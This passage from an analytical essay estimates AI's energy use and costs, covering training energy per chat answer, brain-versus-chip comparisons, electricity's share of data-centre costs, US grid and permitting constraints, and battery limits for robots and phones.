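The training energy per answer is nearly three times the 0.3 watt-hours that Epoch AI estimated for producing a typical answer. Answering would use as much energy as training only after about a trillion answers. If final training runs use between 9.6% and 22.6% of the energy for all research, counting all of that research would raise the figure to between 4 and 9 watt-hours per answer.

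Ostrovsky's estimate for a free chatbot, 0.6 watt-hours including a share of development, allows for much less training energy per answer. Free chatbots often run smaller models, and their owners spread development energy over paying customers and agents too. Dividing training energy by the number of answers is crude in any case, because an agent's long task should be assigned a larger share than a one-line reply.

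The same method works for a person. Assume a career of 40 years with 1,800 working hours a year, or 72,000 hours. The upbringing then adds 49 watt-hours to each hour of work if only the brain counts, and 243 if the whole body does. For the 300 words that a person writes in an hour:

| | Without learning, watt-hours | With learning, watt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 | 69 |
| Human body | 100 | 343 |
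| Chat answer, final run spread over 365 billion answers | 0.34 | 1.2 |
| The same, with all research at the highest estimate | 0.34 | 9 |

The brain uses 58 times as much energy as the chatbot including a human upbringing and the final training run, and 59 times as much excluding both. The ratios are close only by chance, since a different number of answers would change the one that includes training, but Altman's conclusion about short answers doesn't depend on leaving training out. Including all the research would cut the ratio to between 7 and 8.

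The result depends on the model being used enough. It would have to write about 4.5 billion such texts before its energy per text, including the final training run, fell to the brain's 69 watt-hours. Popular chatbots pass that number within days, but a model that few people use may never reach it. Models also go out of date quickly, while a person's education lasts for decades and the person keeps learning on the job. If the owner replaced the model in the example every month with another that took as much energy to train, training would add about 10 watt-hours to each answer.

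## What share of the cost of AI computing is electricity

If a chat answer takes 1.2 watt-hours, including its share of training, its electricity costs about a hundredth of a cent at American industrial prices. In a large American AI data centre, electricity makes up about 7% of the yearly cost, and servers and the network that connects them make up most of the rest.

### A one-gigawatt data centre

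The 7% comes from the inputs to a 2026 cost model by Epoch AI. The model describes a typical site rather than a real one. A large cloud company owns it, fills it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks and buys all its power from the grid. The computing equipment can draw up to 1 gigawatt, but on average it draws 71% of that. (Epoch calls this figure the utilisation rate, but it measures power, not the share of peak operations that the chips achieve.) The PUE is 1.14, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average of state industrial prices weighted by the number of data centre projects in each state:

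1,000,000 kilowatts × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours = 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year

7.1 billion × $0.0834 = $0.59 billion a year

Epoch puts the total cost of ownership at $8.5 million a year per megawatt, or $8.5 billion a year for the whole site. This includes running costs and a yearly charge for the buildings and equipment. An earlier model of a 100-megawatt site with older H100 servers gave $10.8 million per megawatt.

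The PUE is well below the 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for a data centre at peak operation. Epoch AI cites a government-backed survey in which specialised AI facilities averaged 1.14 in 2023, compared with 1.43 for all American data centres. Using 1.4 would raise the bill to $0.73 billion and electricity's share to just over 8%.

### Spreading the cost of equipment over its life

A company buys its chips once but pays for electricity every month, so a comparison has to turn the purchase price into a yearly charge. Epoch does this with a capital recovery factor, which works like the payments on a mortgage. The owner pays the same amount each year, and by the end of the equipment's life the payments have covered both the price and the return that investors expect:

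yearly charge = price × r ÷ [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ]

Here r is the rate of return and n is the life in years. Epoch's factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. A $100 server therefore costs $24 a year.

Electricity's share of the cost depends heavily on how long the computing equipment is assumed to last. If it lasts only three years, Epoch's total rises to about $13 billion a year, and electricity makes up 4.5% of it. If it lasts seven, the total falls to about $7 billion and electricity's share rises to 8.4%, because the electricity bill stays the same.

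These totals also imply a rough price for the servers and networking. Cutting their life from seven years to three adds $6 billion a year and raises the capital recovery factor by about 0.2 at any plausible rate of return, so they must cost around $30 billion. Because Epoch rounds its totals, the price could be from $25 billion to $35 billion.

Construction costs suggest the lower end. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt American data centre costs about $4 billion to build, not counting the hardware. A 1-gigawatt site would then cost $10 billion, or $1.3 billion a year at Epoch's factor for buildings. Combining these figures gives an approximate breakdown:

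| Cost | Billion dollars a year | Share of $8.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | 6 to 6.5 | 71% to 76% |
| Building | 1.3 | 15% |
| Electricity | 0.59 | 7% |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes, land, water, substations and cables | 0.1 to 0.6 | 1% to 7% |

On this breakdown, electricity is a small part of the total cost but at least half of what the owner spends each year after building and equipping the site. An estimate of its share of "operating costs" can therefore be much higher than Epoch's 7% without contradicting it.

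### More expensive power and more expensive chips

Estimates from Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, imply a share twice as high. The company expects a 1-gigawatt site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks to cost up to $47 billion, with electricity at $1.3 billion a year and depreciation at six times as much, as reported in Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Electricity is therefore 14% of the two annual costs combined.

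The difference comes almost entirely from the electricity bill. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports that the research firm Bernstein also gives $1.3 billion, the cost of drawing a full gigawatt continuously for a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. With Epoch's bill of $0.59 billion, electricity's share in Foxconn's estimate falls from 14% to 7%.

Depreciation also leaves out the return investors expect. Foxconn's 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each come to $32 billion, which leaves $15 billion for everything else. Applying Epoch's factors of 0.24 to the racks and 0.13 to the rest gives a yearly charge of $9.7 billion. Electricity at Epoch's price would then be slightly under 6% of the total. The newer equipment costs more per gigawatt, which lowers electricity's share.

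Companies that can't get a grid connection quickly may generate their own power, usually from natural gas. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that this often costs much more than grid power, mainly because the owner has to buy spare generators to match the grid's reliability. At one campus in Texas, the plan is to install 2.3 gigawatts of gas engines for 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment. Some of the extra capacity runs the cooling on hot days, and some covers breakdowns and maintenance.

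Engines cost $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt, and fuel cells cost $3,000 to $4,000. In the same proportion, Epoch's site would need 1.64 gigawatts of engines, which would cost $2.8 billion to $3.3 billion. If the engines last as long as the building, they would add $0.36 billion to $0.43 billion a year, more than half of the grid bill, excluding gas.

The next table changes one assumption in Epoch's model at a time. The on-site power prices are illustrative, not estimates for a particular site.

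| Assumption | Electricity, billion dollars a year | Total | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.59 | 8.5 | 7% |
| Computing equipment lasts three years | 0.59 | 13 | 4.5% |
| Computing equipment lasts seven years | 0.59 | 7 | 8.4% |
| Electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour | 1.06 | 9.0 | 12% |
| On-site power at twice the grid price | 1.18 | 9.1 | 13% |
| On-site power at three times the grid price | 1.77 | 9.7 | 18% |

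Paying double for power can be worthwhile if it gets the site running sooner. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud company earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. Opening six months early would bring in an extra $5 billion to $6 billion, enough to cover the added cost of power at twice the price for about nine years. These figures are revenue, not profit, so the real benefit is smaller. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* gives the same reason why developers accept inefficient generators, including engines from a company that usually supplies cruise ships.

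### Energy in the cost of a training run

An earlier estimate started from training runs instead of buildings. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, studied 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most computation when it came out. They charged each run for the value that its hardware lost while the run lasted. Older chips lose value as better ones appear, and the paper assumes a loss of about 28% a year:

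hardware cost ≈ value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" estimated energy use from chip-hours, much as Epoch later did for Grok 4, and multiplied it by the electricity price. Energy averaged 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy. The chips accounted for 44%, the rest of the servers 29%, and the interconnect between servers 17%.

This method gives a much lower figure than the price of the hardware. Cottier and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 needed $800 million of equipment, but they put the hardware and energy cost of the final training run at only $40 million, because the run used up a small part of the equipment's life.

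The 2024 paper's 9% excludes the cost of the data centre building. Without the building and the smaller costs, Epoch's 2026 model gives 8% to 9%. The two results agree closely, but they are not fully independent, because most of the researchers behind the 2024 paper worked at Epoch.

Adding salaries lowers energy's share further. For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues also counted experiments and research staff. Energy came to 2% to 6% of the total, hardware to 47% to 64%, and staff to 29% to 49%. They assumed that developing a model, including its final training run, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as that run alone. The company accounts that Denain and Wu later examined imply 4 to 10 times as much, so Cottier and colleagues' 2024 paper may overstate the share of staff and understate that of energy.

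Training Grok 4, a more recent model, took an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $26 million at Epoch's electricity price. Renting H100s for a total of 246 million hours would cost $492 million at the $2 an hour Epoch used in its ChatGPT estimate, so electricity is about 5% of the rental price. xAI probably paid more for its power, because it ran gas turbines at the training site.

### Could a power-hungry AI cost less than the minimum wage?

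Byrnes used the low price of electricity to argue that the dispute over the brain's efficiency has little practical importance. In the comments on the prize contest, he wrote that a machine with human abilities could draw 1,000 times as much power as a brain, and its electricity would still cost well under his local minimum wage. At Epoch's price:

20 watts × 1,000 = 20 kilowatts

20 kilowatts × $0.0834 = $1.67 an hour

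Byrnes's arithmetic is right. The American federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour would buy 87 kilowatts of electricity, more than 4,300 times the brain's power.

On Carlsmith's central estimate, such a machine would not even need 1,000 times the brain's power. A site with Blackwell Ultra chips delivers 5.9 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per joule in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 5.9 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per joule = 1,700 watts

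1.7 kilowatts × $0.0834 = 14 cents an hour

In 4-bit arithmetic it would cost 5 cents. The calculation assumes about 3,400 watts of site power for each chip, close to the 3,500 given by Epoch AI's rule of multiplying a chip's rated power by 2.5. An older version of the argument on LessWrong got 200 kilowatts and about $20 an hour because it assumed only 5 billion FLOPs per joule, a figure from supercomputers rather than AI chips.

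But electricity would be the smallest part of the machine owner's costs. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) assume in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* that each Blackwell Ultra rents for $3 an hour, which they consider conservative. One chip at 40% utilisation performs 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs $1.50 an hour to rent. Epoch's model gives about $1.20 for a company that owns its chips. The next table applies these prices across Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

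| FLOP/s needed | Power | Electricity per hour | Chip rental per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 17 watts | 0.14 cents | 1.5 cents |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.7 kilowatts | 14 cents | $1.50 |
| 10¹⁷ | 170 kilowatts | $14 | $150 |

The machine's electricity alone costs less per hour than the federal minimum wage up to about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Including the cost of the chips lowers that limit to about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, only five times Carlsmith's central figure. Chip rents can also rise far above $3 an hour. Ontiveros and colleagues say that large amounts of computing available at short notice cost up to $50 billion a year per gigawatt, or about $12.50 per chip-hour. At that price, a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cost $6.25 an hour.

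Memory could cost even more than arithmetic. Storing as much as Olin-Ammentorp estimates the brain's synapses hold would take 205 to 2,050 chips, which would rent for $615 to $6,150 an hour. Many copies of the system could share those chips if they all used the same weights, as happens when many people use the same chatbot, but they could share much less if each copy changed its own weights as it learned, as a brain changes its synapses.

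The result also depends on utilisation, because the machine is cheap only if its owner can run many copies together. In the earlier example of a chip serving one user, a site delivers only 4.7 billion FLOPs per joule. Reaching 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would then take about 210 kilowatts and 62 chips. Electricity would cost $18 an hour and rent nearly $190 an hour.

Even at a low price per copy, there may not be enough power for everyone to have one. Cannell replied to Byrnes that the world generates less than 5 terawatts of electricity, which could run at most 250 million machines at 20 kilowatts each. He added that energy efficiency matters a great deal for robots, but agreed with Byrnes that the supply of GPUs was a much tighter limit at the time.

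### What a more efficient chip is worth

Chips as efficient as the brain, at Carlsmith's central estimate of 5 × 10¹³ FLOPs per joule, would use 1/85 as much electricity as the 8-bit site above. If they cost the same per unit of computing as current chips, Epoch's data centre would save $0.58 billion of its $8.5 billion annual cost, or slightly under 7%. Even chips that used no electricity could not save more than 7% of that cost.

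The owner would also save something on the building, because a site that draws less power needs fewer chillers and transformers. On the extreme assumption that the whole building became unnecessary, the total saving would reach about 22%. A more ordinary improvement of 40% in operations per joule, the yearly rate in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, would cut the electricity bill by 29% but the total cost by only 2%. Ostrovsky points out that operators who can afford the chips can probably afford the power.

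Energy efficiency is worth much more to a company that cannot get more power. If a new chip performs twice as many operations per joule at the same price per unit of computing, a company with plenty of power and a fixed amount of work saves half its electricity bill, about $0.3 billion a year. A company limited to 1 gigawatt can instead install twice as much computing. At $3 per chip-hour for today's chips, Ontiveros and colleagues' figures imply $12 billion a year in extra rent, while the extra equipment costs $6 billion to $6.5 billion a year. The net gain is about 20 times the first company's saving.

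AI developers might gain more than companies that rent out chips. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic could each earn over $100 billion a year per gigawatt by selling access to their models. That figure comes from a simulation by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its forecasts, and it assumes customers would buy all the output at current prices. Prices would probably fall if every developer doubled its output.

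A company limited by power can also use only so much efficiency. Filling a 1-gigawatt site with chips as efficient as the brain would take 85 times as much equipment, which would cost about $2.2 trillion at present prices. The company would run out of money, or its suppliers would run out of chips, long before it used all the power.

A shortage of power also changes when a company should replace old chips. An H100 and its share of the site's other equipment draw about 1,500 watts, which costs 13 cents an hour, so an owner with spare power can keep renting it out long after newer chips appear. On a site with no spare power, an H100 uses electricity that could run a Rubin chip, which performs about three times as many 8-bit operations per joule at its peak. The owner may then do better to replace the H100 even if it still works.

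## Does energy efficiency limit AI progress?

Inefficient chips could hold AI back if electricity became too expensive, if power companies could not deliver enough of it in time, or if chips came close to a physical limit on operations per joule. The price of electricity is not a serious obstacle in 2026. Slow delivery of electricity is delaying data centres in the United States, which makes efficient chips more valuable there. The physical limit is further off. Ho and colleagues forecast that the energy efficiency of ordinary transistors could still improve more than a hundredfold.

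### The price of electricity

Electricity accounts for about 7% of the yearly cost of Epoch's model data centre. The price of electricity would have to rise more than 13-fold, to about $1.12 per kilowatt-hour, before the data centre spent as much on electricity as on everything else combined.

Actual increases have been much smaller. According to Ostrovsky, average American electricity prices have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s after adjusting for inflation. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose by 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centres. If the model data centre's whole electricity bill rose by 76%, its yearly cost would rise by only about 5%.

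### Power capacity and growth

Running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI calculated this by multiplying the number of each type of chip sold by its rated power, and then by 2.5 for overheads. This is the maximum, reached only if all the chips run at full power at once. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that AI actually used an average of almost 18 gigawatts in 2025, which is lower partly because there were fewer chips for most of the year.

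AI-focused data centres used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, and data centres of all kinds used 1.5%. But a few grids supply much of that demand. Data centres use 5% of the electricity in the United States, over 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia, according to Our World in Data.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, as the largest AI data centre in November 2026. Epoch had put its power at about 946 megawatts in September. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. Epoch AI reports that a Google site held the computing record in August 2024 with the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips, and that a site shared by Amazon and Anthropic had reached 300,000 by June 2025.

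Forecasts for 2030 differ widely. *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) compares several for the United States, including one from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). EPRI's forecast starts from construction projects that developers have announced or begun.

| Forecast for 2030 | What it covers | Terawatt-hours a year | Average gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, in Our World in Data | AI-focused data centres, world | 465 | 53 |
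| IEA, in Our World in Data | All data centres, world | 945 | 108 |
| IEA, in Mytton | All data centres, US | 426 | 49 |
| EPRI, in Mytton | All data centres, US | 383 to 793 | 44 to 91 |
| Ostrovsky | AI data centres, US | up to 876 | up to 100 |

AI data centres could demand Ostrovsky's figure of 100 gigawatts if present trends continue, but they would use 876 terawatt-hours a year only if they drew all of that power all year. Even 100 gigawatts would mean that growth had slowed, because Ostrovsky reports that data centres' power needs have roughly doubled every year, and doubling 30 gigawatts every year would give 960 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

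A single AI site may also come to need more power than any American power plant can generate. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts if earlier trends continue, while the largest American plant can generate about 7. Companies could avoid this limit by training one model at several sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

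### Waiting for the grid

A developer can turn empty land into a working data centre in under two years, but connecting to the grid can take longer. Before a large new site or power plant connects, the grid operator must study how it will change the flow of power and whether the grid needs upgrading. The median wait to connect a new power plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress, which describes this backlog as the main constraint and says there is no shortage of energy as such.

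Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues argue in *US Grid Constraints* (2026) that the American grid cannot keep up. They count only the capacity that a grid operator can rely on when supplies are tightest. Solar farms all stop producing at about the same time each evening, so each new one adds less dependable capacity than the last. Four-hour batteries help with brief shortages, but once a grid has enough of them, the remaining risk comes from longer shortages. The United States is adding over 20 gigawatts each of solar and batteries a year, but dependable capacity from all sources is rising by only about 15 gigawatts a year.

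Factories and homes need some of that capacity too. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the country to have no spare dependable capacity by 2027. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, has already missed its reserve target. For 2027–28 it secured 14.4% above expected peak demand instead of 20%, a gap of about 6.5 gigawatts.

New gas plants will not close the gap quickly. Buyers now wait three to four years for gas turbines and large transformers, about twice as long as they used to. *US Grid Constraints* forecasts less than 10 gigawatts of new gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027.

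Many developers therefore generate power on site. xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days, as Ostrovsky describes. According to SemiAnalysis (2026), Microsoft signed deals for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site capacity in 2026, and Google is installing 930 megawatts of turbines at a campus with no grid connection. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028.

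On-site power has become more practical partly because AI companies now tolerate more interruptions. Data centres traditionally aimed to be available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Many of Meta's AI data centres aim for 99%, which allows about 88 hours, and have no backup generators. But on-site gas turbines pollute the air nearby. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in parts of Memphis after xAI installed turbines there.

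### The Texas pause

Politicians can also delay a data centre. On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, ordered an audit of all data centres seeking to connect to the state's grid and halted approvals until it was complete (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), said it could stop only connections of 75 megawatts or more. The pause exempted smaller sites and those that generated all their own power (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers*).

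On 21 September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, which developers may need for an on-site power plant. The state's environmental agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November. The first permit after that appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*).

The pause on grid connections probably lasted longer, because Abbott had tied it to the audit. On 3 December ERCOT still planned to finish the audit by the 10th and present it to regulators on the 17th, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). By then Abbott had lost his bid for re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January 2027 and has promised her own moratorium. Developers can avoid the grid queue by generating power on site, but a ban on permits would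 still block them.

Requests to connect to the Texas grid overstate what companies will build. The requests total 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres, which is more than five times the grid's record peak demand. Only about 3.4 gigawatts of data centres operate in Texas now, and another 4.7 are under construction, according to Life:Powered's *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, a newsletter from an advocacy group. The chair of the state's utility regulator has said that much of the load "will not actually come here".

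### Is power or the supply of chips the tighter limit?

Goldman Sachs warned that a power shortage could severely limit the AI industry's growth (Fortune, 2025). Ostrovsky thinks American power supply will probably grow to meet demand, since companies willing to pay for chips will probably pay for power too. He also cites an estimate that the grid could free up 76 gigawatts if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their yearly energy use by 0.25%, the equivalent of switching off completely for 22 hours a year. He acknowledges that data centres would already do this if it were easy.

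Ostrovsky argues that American electricity generation has not grown in decades because demand has not, and he cites flat prices as evidence. This part of his case is weak, because flat prices during a period of flat demand are little evidence of how fast suppliers could expand.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues disagree with him less than their title suggests. They expect the grid to fall short but also forecast record construction, with American data-centre capacity additions rising from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 in 2030. They think developers overcame the shortage of large turbines far more easily than many had feared, by buying engines and fuel cells from other manufacturers. Both forecasts suggest American developers will get their power, though often late and at a higher price. The exact figures deserve some caution because SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts.

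China's experience suggests that plentiful electricity isn't enough. After touring the country's AI centres in 2025, the technology analyst Rui Ma said that people there considered energy a "solved problem". Yet Epoch AI put China's share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at 15% in 2025, compared with about 75% for the United States. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. American export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, so chips probably limit AI progress there more than energy does.

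Chips have been scarce in the United States too. Amazon told investors in 2026 that its Trainium2 chip was largely sold out and that customers had reserved nearly all of its successor, as Mytton reports. Memory could also be a bottleneck, because an accelerator can't work without it. SK Hynix and Micron, two of the main makers of high-bandwidth memory, both said in late 2025 that they had already sold their 2026 output.

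The tightest limit can differ from one company to another. A company that has spare power but cannot get enough memory gains almost nothing from a chip that performs the same number of operations with less energy. Mytton does not settle which limit matters most overall.

### Computation under a power cap

The computation a data centre can perform in a given period depends on three quantities:

computation = power × operations per joule × time

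For a site that draws 1 gigawatt all year, using the earlier figure for Blackwell Ultra chips in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation:

10⁹ watts × 5.9 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per joule × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds = 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOPs

If the site cannot get more power, doubling its operations per joule doubles its computation, provided the owner can buy enough new chips. Without better efficiency, doubling the computation would take another gigawatt of power or another year of running time.

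The records for single sites show how much each factor has contributed to growth:

computing capacity, doubling every 7 months: 3.3 times a year

power, doubling every 10 months: 2.3 times a year

operations per joule: 3.3 ÷ 2.3 = 1.4 times a year

The last line agrees with the 40% a year that Epoch AI reports for AI chips. More power accounts for about 70% of the doublings in computing capacity, and better efficiency for about 30%. If the power of the largest site stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, computing capacity would double every 23 months instead of every seven. Efficiency does not limit AI much while companies can keep adding power, but if they could not, it would determine how fast computing capacity grows.

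### Why total energy use keeps rising

AI's total electricity use has risen because the amount of computation has grown faster than efficiency has improved. Developers have used cheaper computation to train larger models, which have attracted more customers. ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. People also use AI for longer tasks, such as agent work.

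In economics, a rebound effect occurs when people use a technology more because it has become more efficient. Mytton argues that cheaper AI could have this effect. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, introduced one of its models at a 75% discount. If a 75% price cut reflected an equal cut in energy per task, total energy use would rise once customers ran more than four times as many tasks.

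Lower electricity bills can't explain much of this growth. A 40% improvement in operations per joule cuts the total cost of a data centre by only about 2%. Newer chips also do more work per dollar spent on hardware, which affects the price more. Amazon, for example, claims that Trainium3 offers 30% to 40% better performance for its price than Trainium2.

In the 2010s, efficiency gains let data centres handle much more work without using much more electricity, largely because companies moved their computing from inefficient server rooms to large cloud facilities. As Mytton points out, the big AI companies already use such facilities, so they cannot make that saving again.

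### From brain efficiency to slower AI progress

Cannell's argument in *Brain Efficiency* about the physical limits of the brain is partly about how fast AI will improve. If the brain is a million times less efficient than the practical limit, engineers could keep improving chips long after AI matched human abilities. He estimates that these improvements would take about two decades at current rates, or much less if AI systems sped up the work. But if the brain is already near the limit, human-level AI would arrive only when conventional chips had little room left to improve, and further progress would be slower.

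His two decades assume that efficiency doubles every year. At 40% a year, a millionfold improvement would take 41 years.

Cannell also argues that near-optimal hardware would limit how fast an AI could think. By his estimate, a brain-like computer that uses 10 watts at the brain's speed would need 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster. Conventional chips have a different limit. It would take about 1,000 GPUs to hold a network the size of the brain, and they could run about 1,000 copies of it at once but not one copy 1,000 times faster.

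Whatever the outcome of the dispute over the physics, the inference rests on an unsupported assumption that AI has to match the brain's efficiency before it can match the brain's abilities. A data centre can draw far more than the brain's 20 watts. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a machine able to do the brain's work would use 85 times as much power as the brain, but its electricity would cost only about 14 cents an hour. AI could therefore reach human level on inefficient chips, and engineers could keep improving the chips afterwards. Even Cannell's fastest brain-like computer would need only 1% of the power of a 1-gigawatt site, although he points out that it would overheat if it were as compact as a brain.

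Companies can also build more chips. By late 2025 manufacturers had delivered the equivalent of about 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 40% of their 8-bit peak, these could perform 1.2 × 10²² FLOP/s:

| FLOP/s needed to match one brain | Brains matched by the chips delivered |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1.2 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 12 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 120,000 |

The table covers only arithmetic and leaves out the memory problem that Cannell describes. It still shows that total AI computing can grow even if individual chips stop improving.

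Better software also makes AI more energy-efficient. Google reports that better models cut the energy used by its median prompt 23-fold in one year, while the energy efficiency of chips improves only about 1.4-fold a year. Nobody knows how long software can keep improving at that rate.

These objections weaken Cannell's conclusion but don't refute it. If chips did reach a physical limit, an AI could no longer increase its computing power quickly by designing better ones. It would need more factories and power stations, which take years to build. Growth in AI's power use also has to slow eventually. The world generated 31,800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 3.6 terawatts, and AI's 30 gigawatts would reach that level by late 2032 if it doubled every year. As AI uses a larger share of the available power, its growth will depend more on efficiency.

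### Robots, phones and other devices

Energy is a much tighter limit for a device that runs on a battery. Suppose a robot has a 2-kilowatt-hour battery and needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. The table shows how long the battery would last if it powered only the computing:

| Hardware | Power | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| As efficient as the brain | 20 watts | 100 hours |
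| Blackwell Ultra chips, 8-bit, at 40% utilisation | 700 watts | 2.9 hours |
| The same chips serving one user | 90 kilowatts | 80 seconds |

The last row is the most realistic for a robot that runs a large language model on board, because the energy used to read the weights is not shared with other users. Many robots need far less computing than a human brain performs, so the table does not rule out useful robots. It does show why a robot's designer would care about a hundredfold difference in efficiency that a data centre can ignore.

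A phone has even less energy available. Its battery holds around 15 watt-hours, and the phone can shed only a few watts of heat before it becomes uncomfortable to hold. At 4 picojoules per bit, reading the weights of a model with three billion 4-bit weights takes about 0.05 joules per token, or half a watt at ten tokens a second. A model with 100 billion 8-bit weights would need 32 watts at the same speed. That would empty the battery in less than half an hour, even if the phone had enough memory for the model and could shed the heat.

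A device with a good connection can send difficult work to a data centre, as chatbot apps already do. This works less well for a drone that is out of range, or for a robot that has to catch itself when it slips and may not have time to wait for a reply.
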